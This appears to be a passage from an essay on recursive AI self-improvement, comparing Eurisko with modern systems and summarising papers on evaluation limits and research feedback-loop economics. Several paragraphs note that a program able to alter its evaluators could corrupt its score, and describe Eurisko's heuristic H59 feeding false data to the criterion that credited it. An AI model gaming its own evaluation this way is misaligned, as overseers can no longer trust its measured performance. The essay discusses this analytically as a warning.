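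Two successors change how the system evaluates agents. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Huxley Gödel Machine estimates the long-term value of an agent's whole line of descendants, so it can favour an agent with a modest score if its descendants do well. Nobody measured anything like this for Eurisko. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, but in separate stages, so that the standard doesn't shift constantly while agents are trying to meet it. This could keep a test from becoming too easy, but it also gives a program that can change its evaluators another way to corrupt its score, which Lenat prevented in Eurisko with protected code.

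*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, identifies evaluation as one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. A test that distinguishes between weak systems may be useless for much stronger ones, and people may be unable to judge superhuman work. If tests don't improve as fast as the systems, self-improvement could stall or begin to make the systems worse. AI could help write new tests, but the report describes making them general and safe enough as an open problem.

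### An expandable vocabulary and a reliable judge

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, combine the two problems Cyrano ran into. They argue that a program capable of open-ended discovery must close a "vocabulary gap" by inventing concepts it can reuse, and a "verifier gap" by deciding which ones are worth keeping. The verifier gap is harder to close because a concept's value may become clear only after the program has used it on problems it could not previously express.

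They propose two conditions for a valuable new concept. It must save more in later solutions than its definition adds, and it must bring at least some previously unreachable problems within the program's search limit. Suppose a new type of slot in Eurisko takes 30 symbols to define and shortens each heuristic that uses it by 5 symbols. Four such heuristics would save only 20 symbols, too few to justify the definition, but ten would save 50, which is enough. To meet the second condition, the slot would also have to let Eurisko find a heuristic it couldn't otherwise have found in the time available. Lenat counted useful new slots, but his totals don't show how many would meet either condition.

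The paper describes Eurisko as an early attempt at a program that extends its own standards of evaluation. It treats Eurisko's self-crediting heuristics as a warning about substitute measures of value, and argues that any such measure needs regular correction against real outcomes. It also cites Lenat and Brown's finding that AM owed much of its success to Lisp, and concludes from this that researchers should test a new concept by removing it and checking whether performance falls, rather than trusting an impression that the program has found something new.

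This is good advice, and following it would have settled several arguments about Eurisko. The paper's claim that some heuristics captured the criterion that scored them is slightly wrong, because H59 only fed that criterion false data. A check against real outcomes might still have exposed H59.

Eurisko could invent new slots but had no reliable way to judge heuristics without Lenat. AlphaEvolve has a reliable test for each problem, but Cao and Yang class it among systems whose vocabulary and test stay fixed. They find no current AI system that clearly invents both its own concepts and its own standards. The contrast between Eurisko and AlphaEvolve fits their theory but doesn't prove it, since their paper reports no experiments and the two programs differ in almost every other respect.

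Genewein and colleagues describe a stronger version of the vocabulary problem, the "abstraction barrier". They think a modern language model trained only on science from before Newton would be very unlikely to work out general relativity. If systems trained on human writing can only recombine human concepts, each system might level off near human ability, but they add that large numbers of them working together could still go well beyond it. AM is a small counterexample to the idea that programs can't form concepts at all, though Lenat had to recognise that its lists of Ts were numbers.

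### Whether improvement now compounds

None of these comparisons shows whether AI self-improvement can now sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines the critical point as the one where a gain in research ability adds enough future productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty of progress. This point isn't tied to a particular level of intelligence, so a program much more capable than Eurisko could still stall.

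The most detailed attempt to estimate how close AI research is to such a point comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They study the whole process of AI research, including people and computers, and ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress if no more of either arrived from outside. This would require the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

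*return to research* × *effect of AI on research* × *effect of algorithms on AI* > 1

Each is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing grows when another grows by 1%. The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. The paper estimates that both triple each year, so the return is 1. The third quantity is about 6.5 when the paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks.

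The second quantity must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%. The paper uses engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The product of the two quantities is then about 0.6, below the 1 needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

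In the earlier series, this corresponds to a *k* of about 0.6. A lasting 1% increase in research effort would eventually raise algorithmic efficiency by 1% directly, then by another 0.6%, then by 0.36%, and so on to a total of about 2.5%. A loop can therefore more than double the effect of outside help without being able to sustain an acceleration. Unlike the series, the model has no fixed ceiling on progress below the threshold, because research continues, but each year's percentage gain gets smaller unless more people or computers are added.

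The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Only the first row of this table is the paper's own calculation.

| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth of research effort | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 0.7 | 23% |

The second row uses a higher estimate of algorithmic progress, also listed in the paper, which would put the estimated 9% above the threshold. The third row illustrates the effect of faster growth in research effort. Such growth is plausible because OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding rose a hundredfold in six months. The 9% is also uncertain because it is based on engineers' reports of their own productivity.

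Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a gain of about 4 times for its later Mythos Preview model. Cunningham and colleagues consider the size of these gains hard to interpret but the upward trend clear. Their calculation leaves out a slower loop, in which better AI earns money that pays for more computers.

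Even a loop that crosses the threshold may later fall below it. AI is likely to help most with tasks that can be tested quickly and with few resources, and the paper predicts that this will produce temporary "growth spurts". If training has two parts that each take half the time, making one infinitely fast only doubles the overall speed, and any further gain has to come from the other part. AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini shows how soon this can happen. If a 23% speed-up of one calculation saved 1% of the training time, that calculation took up only about 5% of the total, so speeding it up could never save more than that.

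Part of this limit is general. The paper cites evidence from industries as different as farming and computer chips that steady progress requires more and more research effort, because new ideas become harder to find. Humans have kept up by adding researchers. Genewein and colleagues note that keeping chips improving at the same pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They estimate that the computing power available to AI, after allowing for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, so a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. Those researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish, and a person or a program would still have to judge the results.
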